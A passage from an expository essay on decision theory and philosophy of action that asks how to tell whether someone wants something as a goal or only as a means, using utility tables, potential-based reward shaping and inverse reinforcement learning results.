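To help see what went wrong, we can apply the diagnostic test by asking him to choose between a red car and a blue car with the same price, durability and fuel consumption. If he prefers the red car, his wife's pleasure in the colour is one of his goals and belongs on the list. A blue car that is one pound cheaper then no longer dominates the red one, and the circle doesn't arise. If he is always indifferent between cars that differ only in colour, and his preferences are transitive, colour can't affect his other choices either. The cheap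 red car would be exactly as good as the cheap blue one, and the durable red car as good as the durable blue one, so he could not prefer cheap to durable in one pair of colours and durable to cheap in the other. Likewise, since a = b and c = d for Ruth, exercise can't affect how she ranks any two outcomes, even outcomes that also differ in health.

### Weak dominance in game theory

In game theory, one act weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. A state is something the agent's act does not influence, such as the weather or another player's simultaneous move. But the rows of the four-cell table differ in whether the agent achieves G, which M often influences.

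The walker with the umbrella shows why we need to distinguish the two. Suppose she no longer minds carrying it, so staying dry is worth 10 and getting wet is worth 0, with or without the umbrella. If it rains, taking the umbrella gives her 10 and leaving it gives her 0. If it does not rain, she gets 10 either way. Taking the umbrella therefore weakly dominates leaving it, in the game theorist's sense. But the umbrella is a pure means, because she doesn't care whether she has it if she is going to stay dry anyway, or if she is going to get wet anyway.

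The opposite mistake is to treat the rows of the four-cell table as states of the world. The patient would then reason that, whether or not she recovers, she is better off by 1 without the medicine. So she would not take it, and her chance of recovery would be 0.1 instead of 0.8. Her reasoning would be sound if the medicine had no effect on her recovery. Nadia could make the same mistake and keep exercising because exercise is better for her in both rows, even when it harms her health so much that she should stop.

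### Tie-breakers and major goals

The weak dominance principle compares a with b and c with d, but it does not compare b (G without M) with c (M without G). So if M passes the test, we know that the agent wants M for itself, but not how much.

Suzumura and Xu describe four types of people who give different weights to choice. Suppose a diner gets steak or fish, either chosen from a menu or served as the only dish. Let G be getting steak and M be having a menu. All but the last type prefer steak to fish when there is no choice.

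| Type | Ranking | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme consequentialist | a = b > c = d | Only the dish |
| Strong consequentialist | a > b > c > d | The dish, then the menu |
| Strong non-consequentialist | a > c > b > d | The menu, then the dish |
| Extreme non-consequentialist | a = c > b = d | Only the menu |

For the extreme consequentialist, a menu is at most a means of getting steak. The other three types meet the strict version of the principle. The strong consequentialist cares about having a menu only when the dishes are equally good. The strong non-consequentialist would rather have fish from a menu than steak without one, and cares about the dish only when the menus are equally long. Both have lexicographic preferences, which rank options as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

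Suzumura and Xu need further conditions to tell these types apart. One of them, robustness, applies to a diner who prefers steak to fish when each is the only dish on its menu. If she also prefers steak from one menu to fish from another, then adding a dish to the fish menu must not change that preference. The strong consequentialist meets this condition, but the strong non-consequentialist violates it because she prefers fish whenever its menu is longer.

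Exercise can have the same range of weights. In this table, exercise adds the same amount of utility whether or not the person is healthy, and her chance of health without exercise is 0.6. The last column shows how far exercise could lower that chance before she stopped exercising.

| | a | b | c | d | Largest fall she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise as a near tie-breaker | 100 | 99 | 1 | 0 | About 0.01 |
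| Nadia | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 | About 0.33 |
| Exercise as the major goal | 100 | 1 | 99 | 0 | Any fall |

The limit is the value of exercise divided by the value of health, or (a − b)/(b − d). For the three people this is 1/99, 25/75 and 99. The probability can't fall by more than 0.6 here, so the last person exercises even if doing so is certain to make her ill. All three pass the test equally well.

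The first person is only nearly lexicographic. If exercise were a true tie-breaker for her, she would refuse any exercise that lowered her chance of health, however slightly. No expected-utility model could then represent her preferences over gambles. She would rank health without exercise below having both and above having neither, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's third condition would require some gamble between both and neither to be as good as health without exercise. But every such gamble carries some risk of illness, and she would not accept any risk of illness for exercise. She could still rank the four certain outcomes in order, which is all the weak dominance principle needs. A scientist who prefers the simpler of two theories only when they are otherwise equally good would pass the test for simplicity in the same way.

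If all three people had to choose between health without exercise and exercise without health, only the one for whom exercise is the major goal would choose exercise. Nadia and the person for whom exercise is nearly a tie-breaker would both choose health. To tell those two apart, we would have to find out how much risk to their health each would accept to keep exercising.

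## When choices cannot show which property is the goal

We can apply the weak dominance principle only if we know how someone compares being healthy with exercise and being healthy without it, and she may never face that choice. Suppose that everyone who exercises is healthy and nobody else is. G and M then always occur together, and each of her options is a gamble between having both (a) and having neither (d). Ruth, Tom and Nadia all have a = 100 and d = 0, so they rank all such gambles the same way. Any other model with a greater than d fits their choices just as well, whatever b and c are. Even a model with b = 150 and c = −50 fits, although in that model exercise makes the person worse off by 50 whether or not she is healthy.

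### Three models that fit the same choices

Choices may not show whether exercise or health is the goal, even when people sometimes have one without the other. Suppose Omar's chance of being healthy is p = 0.8 if he exercises and q = 0.4 if he does not. Over the years he is sometimes ill despite exercising and sometimes healthy without it, so all four outcomes occur. But suppose his options differ only in how likely they make him to exercise. If he joins a running club, for example, he will probably exercise more, without changing p or q.

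Let m be the chance that he exercises if he takes a given option. The option's expected utility is

m V(M) + (1 − m) V(not M) = V(not M) + m [V(M) − V(not M)]

where V(M) = pa + (1 − p)c and V(not M) = qb + (1 − q)d, as before. With p and q fixed, m is the only thing that differs between options. If V(M) is greater than V(not M), Omar always takes the option with the larger m, and we learn nothing else from his choices. Here are three models of what he wants.

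| | a | b | c | d | V(M) | V(not M) | Advantage of exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health only | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Exercise only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Finding out how much he would pay to exercise doesn't help either. If each pound he keeps adds 0.1 to his utility, he will pay up to £40 in all three models. Keeping a record of his health doesn't help, because it only improves our estimates of p and q.

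### Two choices that separate the models

Omar can now take a pill that makes him healthy with probability 0.9 without any exercise. He can also do a gentler kind of exercise that leaves his chance of health at 0.4.

| | Health only | Exercise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill (health at 0.9) | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary exercise (health at 0.8) | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Gentle exercise (health at 0.4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

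If he has to choose between the pill and ordinary exercise, he takes the pill only if he wants health alone. If he has to choose between the pill and gentle exercise, he also takes the pill if he wants both health and exercise. We can therefore identify the health-only model from the first choice and distinguish the other two models using the second.

These choices separate the three models in the table, but they don't rule out every other model. Suppose Omar has a slight taste for exercise, with a = 10, b = 9.5, c = 0.5 and d = 0. Ordinary exercise is then worth 8.1 to him and the pill 8.55, so he takes the pill, just as he would if he cared only about health. We can detect the taste by lowering the pill's success rate until he switches to ordinary exercise. If he wants only health, he switches when the rate falls below 0.8. With the slight taste, he switches at about 0.85. If he wants both,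 as in the table, he won't give up ordinary exercise even for a pill that always works, because health without exercise is worth only 5 to him.

No single choice can show that Omar is exactly indifferent between two options, because he has to pick one even when he likes them equally. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that complete indifference is consistent with any choices at all if we see only what a person picks. They prove that preferences inferred from a growing set of pairwise choices can still converge on the true preference. Their main condition is that whenever one option is at least as good as another, some option close to the first is strictly better than some option close to the second. Omar meets this condition if he wants only health, since he prefers a pill with a success rate of 0.81 to ordinary exercise, and ordinary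 exercise to a pill with a rate of 0.79. Those two choices show that whatever he feels about exercise itself is worth less to him than a 0.01 chance of health. Further choices can narrow that range but never reduce it to zero.

The theorem concerns preferences, and utilities are harder to recover. *Preference Identification*, an earlier version of the paper, shows that under suitable conditions, any preference that fits all the choices so far approaches the true one as choices accumulate. For utility functions, it shows only that they approach the true one if they are carefully selected from those that fit.

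### How much the options have to vary

Each option is a lottery over the four cells, so we can describe it by the probabilities of a, b, c and d, in that order. Ordinary exercise is (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0) and no exercise is (0, 0.4, 0, 0.6). Switching from one option to another moves probability between cells. Since the four probabilities always add up to 1, the changes in any move add up to zero. At most three moves can therefore be independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

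Suppose we know all of an agent's preferences over the available lotteries and over gambles between them, and the agent is not indifferent between all the lotteries. These preferences fix the utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit, if and only if the lotteries vary in three independent directions. The model is then identified, meaning that no rival utility model fits equally well. With fewer directions, we can change the utilities without affecting any comparison the agent faces.

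Omar's four options vary in exactly three directions. Going from no exercise to the pill moves probability from "neither" to "health only". Going from ordinary to gentle exercise moves probability from "both" to "exercise only". Going from no exercise to ordinary exercise moves it from the cells without exercise to the cells with it, which no combination of the first two moves can do. A second pill with a success rate of 0.7 would not add a fourth direction, because it moves probability between the same two cells as the first.

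Suppose we take away the gentle exercise. Omar can choose between ordinary exercise, no exercise and pills of any strength, but exercise always comes with a 0.8 chance of health. We can then learn the value of 0.8a + 0.2c relative to b and d, but not a and c separately. The model in which he wants both, with utilities 7, 5, 2 and 0, makes the same predictions as one with 8, 5, −2 and 0, since ordinary exercise is worth 6 in each. Exercise passes the weak dominance test in the first model but fails it in the second, where he likes exercise when he is healthy and dislikes it when he is ill. Likewise, we cannot distinguish the health-only model (10, 10, 0, 0) from one with utilities 9.5, 10, 2 and 0, in which exercise is not a pure means.

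The missing direction is not needed if we assume that exercise adds the same amount of utility with health as without it. An option's expected utility then depends only on its overall chance of exercise and its overall chance of health, so two independent directions are enough. Ordinary exercise, no exercise and one pill provide them. But the assumption rules out interaction between exercise and health in advance, which is risky when the dispute is about someone who may enjoy exercise only when healthy.

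If we only want to know whether exercise is a pure means, we also don't have to guarantee anyone's health. We can offer a choice between exercise and a pill that give the same chance of health, then repeat the offer at a different chance. If someone is indifferent both times, a = b and c = d. One matched pair isn't enough. The man who likes exercise when he is healthy (10 with it, 8 without) hates it when he is ill (0 with it, 3 without). If the pill and the exercise each give him a 0.6 chance of health, his expected gain from exercising when healthy, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, equals his expected loss from exercising when ill, 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. He is therefore indifferent, just as Ruth would be, but at a 0.8 chance of health he prefers to exercise.

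All of these methods combine several choices, so they assume that the person wants the same things each time. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026), which puts Ludwig von Mises's theory of purposeful action into formal logic, omits this assumption by design. In its system, choices alone reveal a person's ranking of ends, and no axiom connects the ranking at one time with the ranking at another. Without a stronger assumption, Omar's choice of a pill on Tuesday is no evidence of why he exercised on Monday. That seems too strict for tastes that last for years, but it is a reason to make the choices close together in time.

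### Goals and means in a sequence of steps

So far, each outcome has been a single event. But people usually reach a goal in several steps, and we can also ask whether they value a particular step for itself. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science about agents that learn by trial and error, has a standard model for this. At each moment the agent is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state with certain probabilities. Each transition brings a reward, which is a number. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the total for a history with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is

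r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This total is the history's return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent follows its policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state. A state can have a high value just because of the rewards that follow it. Reward therefore seems to correspond to being a goal, while value seems to correspond to being a goal, a means or both.

Suppose Omar starts at home, exercises, and then becomes healthy, and the discount factor is 0.9. Exercising brings no reward, and becoming healthy brings a reward of 10. The value of having exercised is 10, and the value of his starting state is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. In this model, exercise looks like a pure means to health.

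People who train artificial agents often add rewards for intermediate steps, because an agent that gets nothing until the end may take a long time to find the goal. But these rewards can keep the agent from reaching it. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and gains 100 for reaching its destination, without discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the destination, the bicycle gains 2 by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back. It can then gain 1 per round trip indefinitely without arriving. In an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), a bonus of this kind turned forward movement into a goal, and a simulated cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

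The remedy is to take away 3 for every move back. A round trip then costs 2, as it did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for going from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The same policies are optimal before and after this change, whichever numbers we choose and whatever the transition probabilities are.

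In Omar's case, let the potential be 5 once he has exercised and 0 in every other state.

| | Reward for exercising | Reward for becoming healthy | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| With the potential | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |

The second model gives almost half of the reward to exercise, but the starting value is still 9. The value of having exercised falls from 10 to 5. Klassen shows that, in general, the value of every state falls by that state's potential. Since the fall is the same whichever action the agent takes next, the ranking of actions doesn't change.

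We can also see this by adding up the extra rewards along a history. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discounting, when the agent leaves. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to climbing a hill, where the energy needed depends on the two end points and not on the path. After T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. The agent's policy doesn't affect the first state. If the history goes on for ever, discounting shrinks γᵀΦ(s_T) to zero, provided that the potentials are bounded.

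If the history ends, its final state needs a potential of zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose Omar could instead use his energy after exercising for a hobby worth 8 to him and never become healthy. With a potential of zero at both endings, the rewards are 5 for health and 3 for the hobby, so he still prefers health by 2. Giving the hobby ending a potential of 5 would raise its reward to 8 + 4.5 − 5 = 7.5, and he would choose it.

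Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition to the rewards can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless we know more about the environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that this holds even when we know that certain transitions are impossible. They need only assume that wherever two different states could follow the present one, the agent could have separate actions leading to each.

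The original guarantee assumes a fixed potential. In current systems, the extra rewards often change as the agent learns. Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews such changing rewards in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A changing potential is still harmless if the agent loses as much on leaving a state as it gained on arriving there.

### Whether the middle step has become a goal

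Exercise has a reward of 4.5 in the second model, so Omar now seems to want it for itself. We can check this by applying the weak dominance principle to whole histories. Suppose he can also take a pill that leads to health without exercise, and that both routes sometimes end in illness. The pill has a potential of 0, so becoming healthy after it still gives a reward of 10. Falling ill after exercise gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5.

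| History | Original return | Return with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise, then health | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Pill, then health | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Exercise, then illness | 0 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 |
| Pill, then illness | 0 | 0 |

In both models a = b = 9 and c = d = 0, so exercise is a pure means. Omar gets the 4.5 in anticipation of the reward for health, and he loses it at the next step whether or not he becomes healthy. If he really enjoyed exercise, he would keep the 4.5. The four returns would then be 13.5, 9, 4.5 and 0, and exercise would pass the test.

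So the two models express the same preference over whole histories. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves in general that the returns of all possible histories shift by the same constant if and only if the two sets of rewards differ by a potential that is equal in all possible starting states, apart from rewards for transitions that can never occur. Such a shift only moves the zero of the utility scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the potential as credit that we give to a state and then subtract from any history that starts there.

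A result about learning also suggests that a potential is closer to a belief than to a desire. Many learning agents estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state, and update these estimates with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares an agent that receives the extra rewards with one that receives only the original rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. So instead of rewarding Omar for exercise, we could have started him off expecting exercise to lead to something good.

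One could object that a reward of 4.5 might describe how much Omar enjoys exercise at the time. The two models would then describe different lives, one in which he gets all his satisfaction from becoming healthy and another in which he gets some of it earlier and less later. But if he prefers one life to the other, the description of the outcomes must include that preference, and the returns will no longer be equal. If he has no preference, the difference in enjoyment isn't a difference in what he wants.

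### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a psychologist trying to understand what motivates a mouse. In a single environment, infinitely many reward functions may fit what the mouse does.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much an agent's choices leave undetermined about its rewards. They study agents that choose better actions more often but not always the best one, so we can infer how much better one action is than another from how often the agent chooses each. Suppose we know these frequencies exactly in an environment with 100 states and four actions in each. There are 400 rewards to find, one for each action in each state. The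 four frequencies in each state add up to 1, so only three of them are independent, which gives us 300 numbers in all. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that for any values we assign to the states, exactly one set of rewards yields both those values and the observed behaviour.

The problem arises because an action's total value combines its immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to. These two parts roughly correspond to the value of exercise in itself and its value as a means.

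We can separate them by varying the discount factor, which makes Omar more or less patient, while keeping each model's rewards fixed. The first return in each entry is for exercise followed by health, and the second is for the pill followed by health.

| Discount factor | Original rewards | Rewards with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 and 5 | 7 and 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 and 9 | 9 and 9 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 and 9.5 | 9.25 and 9.5 |

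With the original rewards he is always indifferent. With the other rewards he prefers exercise when he is impatient and the pill when he is very patient, because the advance of 4.5 and the later deduction of 5 cancel out only at a discount factor of 0.9. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant.

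Their claim about environments seems to conflict with the theorem of Ng and colleagues that adding a potential does not change the optimal policies in any environment, but the two results make different assumptions about what a reward can depend on. Suppose the gym is now shut half the time, and Omar gets neither exercise nor health when it is shut. His alternative is a weak pill with a 0.6 chance of health, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4 in every model.

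- With the original rewards, setting out for the gym is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, so he takes the pill.
- If he gets 4.5 only when he actually exercises, setting out is worth 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, so he also takes the pill.
- If he gets 4.5 just for setting out, it is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 6.75, so he goes to the gym.

Ng and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state, so the expected bonus shrinks when the gym is often shut. Cao and colleagues let it depend only on the present state and the action, so the bonus for setting out stays at 4.5 and we can detect it in the new environment. If we don't know which kind of reward Omar has, observing him in more environments with the same discount factor will not rule out a potential. We would need to vary the discount factor, or accept that the potential makes no difference to his preferences over whole histories.

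Two environments may also be too similar to identify the rewards. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It works like the count of independent directions for Omar's lotteries. For two agents with the same rewards in different environments, they arrange the transition probabilities and discount factors in a large matrix. With n states, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains that many independent directions. Assuming that the rewards are a weighted sum of a few known features also helps, much as assuming additive utilities reduced the number of directions from three to two.

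They warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. The same is true of the four-cell table. If gentle exercise gave Omar a 0.79 chance of health instead of 0.4, his options would still vary in three directions, but the third would depend on a difference of 0.01, and a slight mistake about his beliefs could easily hide it.

We can't identify some rewards no matter how many agents we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with a variable that changes on its own, such as the weather. We may learn that Omar prefers running in sunshine to running in rain, because he can choose when to run. But he can't make the sun shine, so we can't learn from his choices whether he also likes sunshine when he isn't running. For the same reason, if none of his options affected his health, we couldn't learn from his choices whether health was one of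 his goals.

For some purposes this ignorance is harmless. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which rewards that fit two agents also lead to the best policy in a third environment, even if they are not the true rewards. When those conditions hold, we could predict what Omar will do without knowing why. If the third environment breaks the link between exercise and health in a way the first two didn't, we will usually need to know more.

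### When we do not know how rational the agent is

The methods above assume that Omar takes suitable means to his ends, and that we know what he believes. Suppose he cares only about health but thinks the pill works 70 per cent of the time, when it actually works 90 per cent. Ordinary exercise is then worth 8 to him and the pill 7, so he exercises. If we assume his beliefs are true, we will wrongly conclude that he values exercise for itself.

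We could ask him what he believes, or demonstrate the pill. But his mistakes may lie in how he reasons. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that if they do, we can't infer his goals from behaviour alone. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, since a planner could produce the policy whatever the rewards are. Here are four accounts of Omar that predict the same choices.

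| What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| Health | He takes the best means to it |
| Each act that he in fact performs | He does what he wants most at that moment and ignores what follows |
| Nothing | He follows fixed habits |
| Illness | He always takes the worst means to it |

On the second account, everything he does is a goal and nothing is a means. He exercises or takes a pill because he wants to do that in just those circumstances. Holding his health fixed won't refute this account. If he is willing to take the pill when it is as effective as exercise, then on this account that is one of the situations in which he wants to take a pill. Observing him in more environments doesn't help either, because each account already fits everything he would do in all of them.

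We cannot single out the first account by its simplicity, because it is not much simpler than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards together. Any correct account contains enough information to generate Omar's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. We can turn such a description into the second or third account by adding a few lines of code, so those two are about as simple as any account can be. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses both the goal and the planner. This assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a sufficiently strange one any account could be the shortest.

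They also argue that a sensible account of a real person is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, supported by the variety of human judgments about rationality and by the failure of past attempts to find a simple rule. It is weaker for an idealised agent like Ruth. "She wants health and takes the best means to it" is a very short description, so the sensible and degenerate accounts of her would probably tie on simplicity. Even then, we could not say whether she wants exercise as a means.

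The practical stakes can be high. Suppose a doctor wants to act in Omar's interest and knows how he behaves, but assumes nothing about his planner. Whatever she does, there is a reward function consistent with his behaviour on which her regret is at least half as large as the worst possible. (Regret is the gap between the best expected return and the one she achieves.)

Yet people judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these don't come from observation alone. The four-cell table depends on such assumptions. If we assume Omar maximises expected utility and that we know his beliefs, three independent directions are enough to recover his utilities. We could relax this by allowing for particular errors, such as impatience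 or forgetfulness, and testing for each one. We can also ask Omar why he exercises, but his answer is also behaviour, so we can use it only if we assume he is usually honest and knows his own reasons.

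## Where the weak dominance principle gives the wrong answer

Even if we know all four of someone's utilities, the weak dominance principle can misclassify what she wants. Its proof assumes that the outcomes list every goal she has and that she values outcomes equally if they agree on all those goals, but either assumption can fail. Some things people want also fit badly into a choice between "goal" and "means".

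### A goal that nobody listed

Priya cares about her health and about company, and about nothing else. Her utility is 10G + 4H, where G is 1 if she is healthy and H is 1 if she has company, and each is otherwise 0. She always runs with a club and spends her other mornings alone. If the outcomes mention only health and exercise, her table is:

| | With exercise | Without exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 14 | 10 |
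| Not healthy | 4 | 0 |

Exercise adds 4 in both rows, so it passes even the strict version of the test. But exercise doesn't appear in her utility function. If we add company to the list, exercise no longer makes a difference.

| | With exercise | Without exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with company | 14 | 14 |
| Healthy, alone | 10 | 10 |
| Not healthy, with company | 4 | 4 |
| Not healthy, alone | 0 | 0 |

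We could have suspected this because the 4 depends on her circumstances. Let r be her chance of company when she exercises and s her chance when she does not. The short table then gives exercise a value of 4(r − s) in each row. If the club meets on only half of her running days, exercise seems to be worth 2. If the club closes and a friend starts dropping in whenever she stays at home, exercise seems to be worth −4, although her tastes have not changed. To find out whether she cares about exercise or company, we can offer her a solitary run, or breakfast with the same friends.

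Leaving one goal off the list can also hide another. Suppose someone enjoys running for itself, which raises her utility by 4, but it makes her knees ache, which lowers it by 4. If avoiding knee pain isn't on the list, the two effects cancel, so a = b and c = d, and running looks like a pure means.

Listing more goals takes work because each new yes-or-no property doubles the number of rows. Assuming that the goals' values add up would reduce this work, but only by ruling out interactions between them in advance.

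### Whether the list can be complete

In three studies in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), people listed their objectives for an important decision and left out nearly half of those they later identified as relevant. They considered the omitted objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed, and a case study of strategic decisions at a high-tech firm had similar results. People may be too ready to accept an objective once they see it, which would inflate the figure. Even so, a modeller who only asks Priya what she cares about should expect to miss some of her goals.

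In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) later compared several ways to help people list more objectives. People listed more, with no loss of quality, when they were given the names of categories of objectives, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. The other methods helped less.

A longer list may still be incomplete, and the test can't show that nothing is missing. Whenever a is greater than b, a critic can suggest another property that accompanies exercise and claim that the person really wants that property.

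Pleasure is the hardest candidate to rule out. Mill held in *Utilitarianism* that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two parts of the same phenomenon". If he is right, a critic can always say that Tom, who loves exercise and doesn't care about his health, wants only the pleasure of running.

Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, accepts a close link between desire and pleasure but rejects this conclusion. He holds that desiring something is roughly being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of it for its own sake. The thought need not be about pleasure, since someone can be pleased now by the thought that flowers will grow on her grave.

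Fehige also imagines a writer who spends her last months struggling to finish a book she wants people to read after her death. As soon as she dies, someone throws the typescript away. She loses no pleasure, but Fehige thinks this harms her, because she wanted people to read the book and not merely to believe that they would. If, while she is alive, she prefers an outcome in which people read the book to one in which she is just as happy but they don't, pleasure can't be the missing goal that explains her preference.

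We can test other suggested goals in the same way, one at a time. The conclusion that exercise is a goal is therefore provisional. It becomes more secure each time we separate exercise from another goal that someone had reason to suggest and find that exercise keeps its value.

### A goal that comes in degrees

Ben cares only about the fitness of his heart, which a doctor scores as 10, 6 or 2, and his utility equals the score. A modeller counts both 10 and 6 as "healthy". Ben believes that if he is healthy and exercises, he has a 3/4 chance of scoring 10 and a 1/4 chance of scoring 6. If he is healthy without exercise, he believes these chances are reversed. Being healthy is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 to him with exercise and 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 without it.

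| | With exercise | Without exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9 | 7 |
| Not healthy | 2 | 2 |

Exercise passes the weak version of the test, although Ben wants it purely as a means to a better score. The table doesn't really hold his goal fixed, because exercise still improves his chances within the "healthy" row. With one row for each score, exercise makes no difference:

| | With exercise | Without exercise |
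|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Score of 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Score of 2 | 2 | 2 |

Real goals often vary continuously, so we can't always give every level its own row, but we can limit the error by making the rows narrower. Ben's "healthy" row contains outcomes up to 4 units of utility apart, so the coarse description alone could create any gap up to 4. If no row spanned more than half a unit, a gap of 2 would need some other explanation. Narrower rows require more comparisons, though, and if we rely on what people happen to do, we have fewer observations for each.

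If we hold only today's health fixed, Ruth will still prefer to exercise, because she expects it to keep her healthy next year. The test works for her only if "healthy" covers all the health she cares about, including her health in old age.

### When the value of the means depends on the goal

Kofi runs races. If he wins, he would much rather have won fairly. If he loses, he would slightly prefer the race to have been rigged, because then he has less reason to doubt his ability. Here M is a fair race and G is winning.

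| | Fair race | Rigged race |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 10 | 2 |
| Loses | 0 | 1 |

Fairness fails the test because it makes losing worse. But Kofi doesn't value it only as a means to winning, since he cares about it a great deal when he has already won. Martin Sandbu argues in *Valuing Processes* (2007) that people can value a process non-instrumentally but dependently, meaning that its value to them depends on its results but isn't just the value of those results. The man who likes exercise when he is healthy and hates it when he is ill has the same kind of attitude.

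A property can fail the test without being a pure means. A pure means makes no difference in either row, but fairness adds 8 in the row where Kofi wins and takes away 1 in the row where he loses. We can report the rows separately, saying that Kofi wants a fair race for itself if he wins and wants to avoid one if he loses, but this doesn't give a simple yes or no on whether fairness is a goal. We could get one by weighting the rows by their probabilities, but the answer might depend on which probabilities we used, as it did when we divided up the value of exercise.

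G. E. Moore's isolation test would miss Kofi's interest in fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore asks us to imagine things existing "in absolute isolation" and to judge whether their existence would be good. In a four-cell table, this roughly amounts to comparing c with d. The person who enjoys exercise only when she is healthy has c = d = 0, so exercise would have no value for her on Moore's test either. The weak dominance principle does better because it also compares a with b.

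The principle can err in the other direction when two things are useful only together. For example, someone wants to cross a stony beach and needs both her shoes to do it.

| | Left shoe | No left shoe |
|---|---|---|
| Right shoe | 10 | 0 |
| No right shoe | 0 | 0 |

The left shoe passes the weak version of the test, and by the same reasoning so does the right shoe. She wants neither for itself, and each is useful only with the other. The strict version excludes the shoes, but it also excludes exercise for the person who enjoys it only in good health. To tell the two cases apart, we can supply the suspected result in another way. If there is a boardwalk across the beach, all four outcomes are worth 10 and the shoes no longer matter. Nothing similar would make Kofi indifferent to fairness after a win, unless he wants something further from a fair victory, such as other people's respect. We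 would have to think of that further thing before we could test for it.

Sometimes a thing's value depends on whether it is useful, not on whether the goal is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Christine Korsgaard's suggestion that people may value beautifully enamelled frying pans for their own sakes, but only if the pans are useful. Suppose dinner is worth 10 to a cook, and her handsome pan is worth a further 2 as long as it cooks well.

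| | Dinner, with pan | Dinner, without pan | No dinner, with pan | No dinner, without pan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pan cooks well | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| The pan has warped | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the outcomes leave out the pan's condition, the cook's utilities seem to change when the pan warps. For Priya, a change like this was a sign of a missing goal, but the cook may have no further goal. We can fix this by including the pan's condition in the outcomes, but then facts about what promotes dinner no longer affect only the probabilities. They also affect the utilities.

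These cases support adding a third class to "instrumental" and "intrinsic", for things that a person wants for their own sake but only because she wants something else. For example, someone may want happiness to be spread evenly. She prefers equal shares even when the total is the same, so equality isn't her means of increasing the total. But she would stop caring about equal shares of happiness if she stopped caring about happiness, and she cares about equal shares of money only for their effects on people's happiness.

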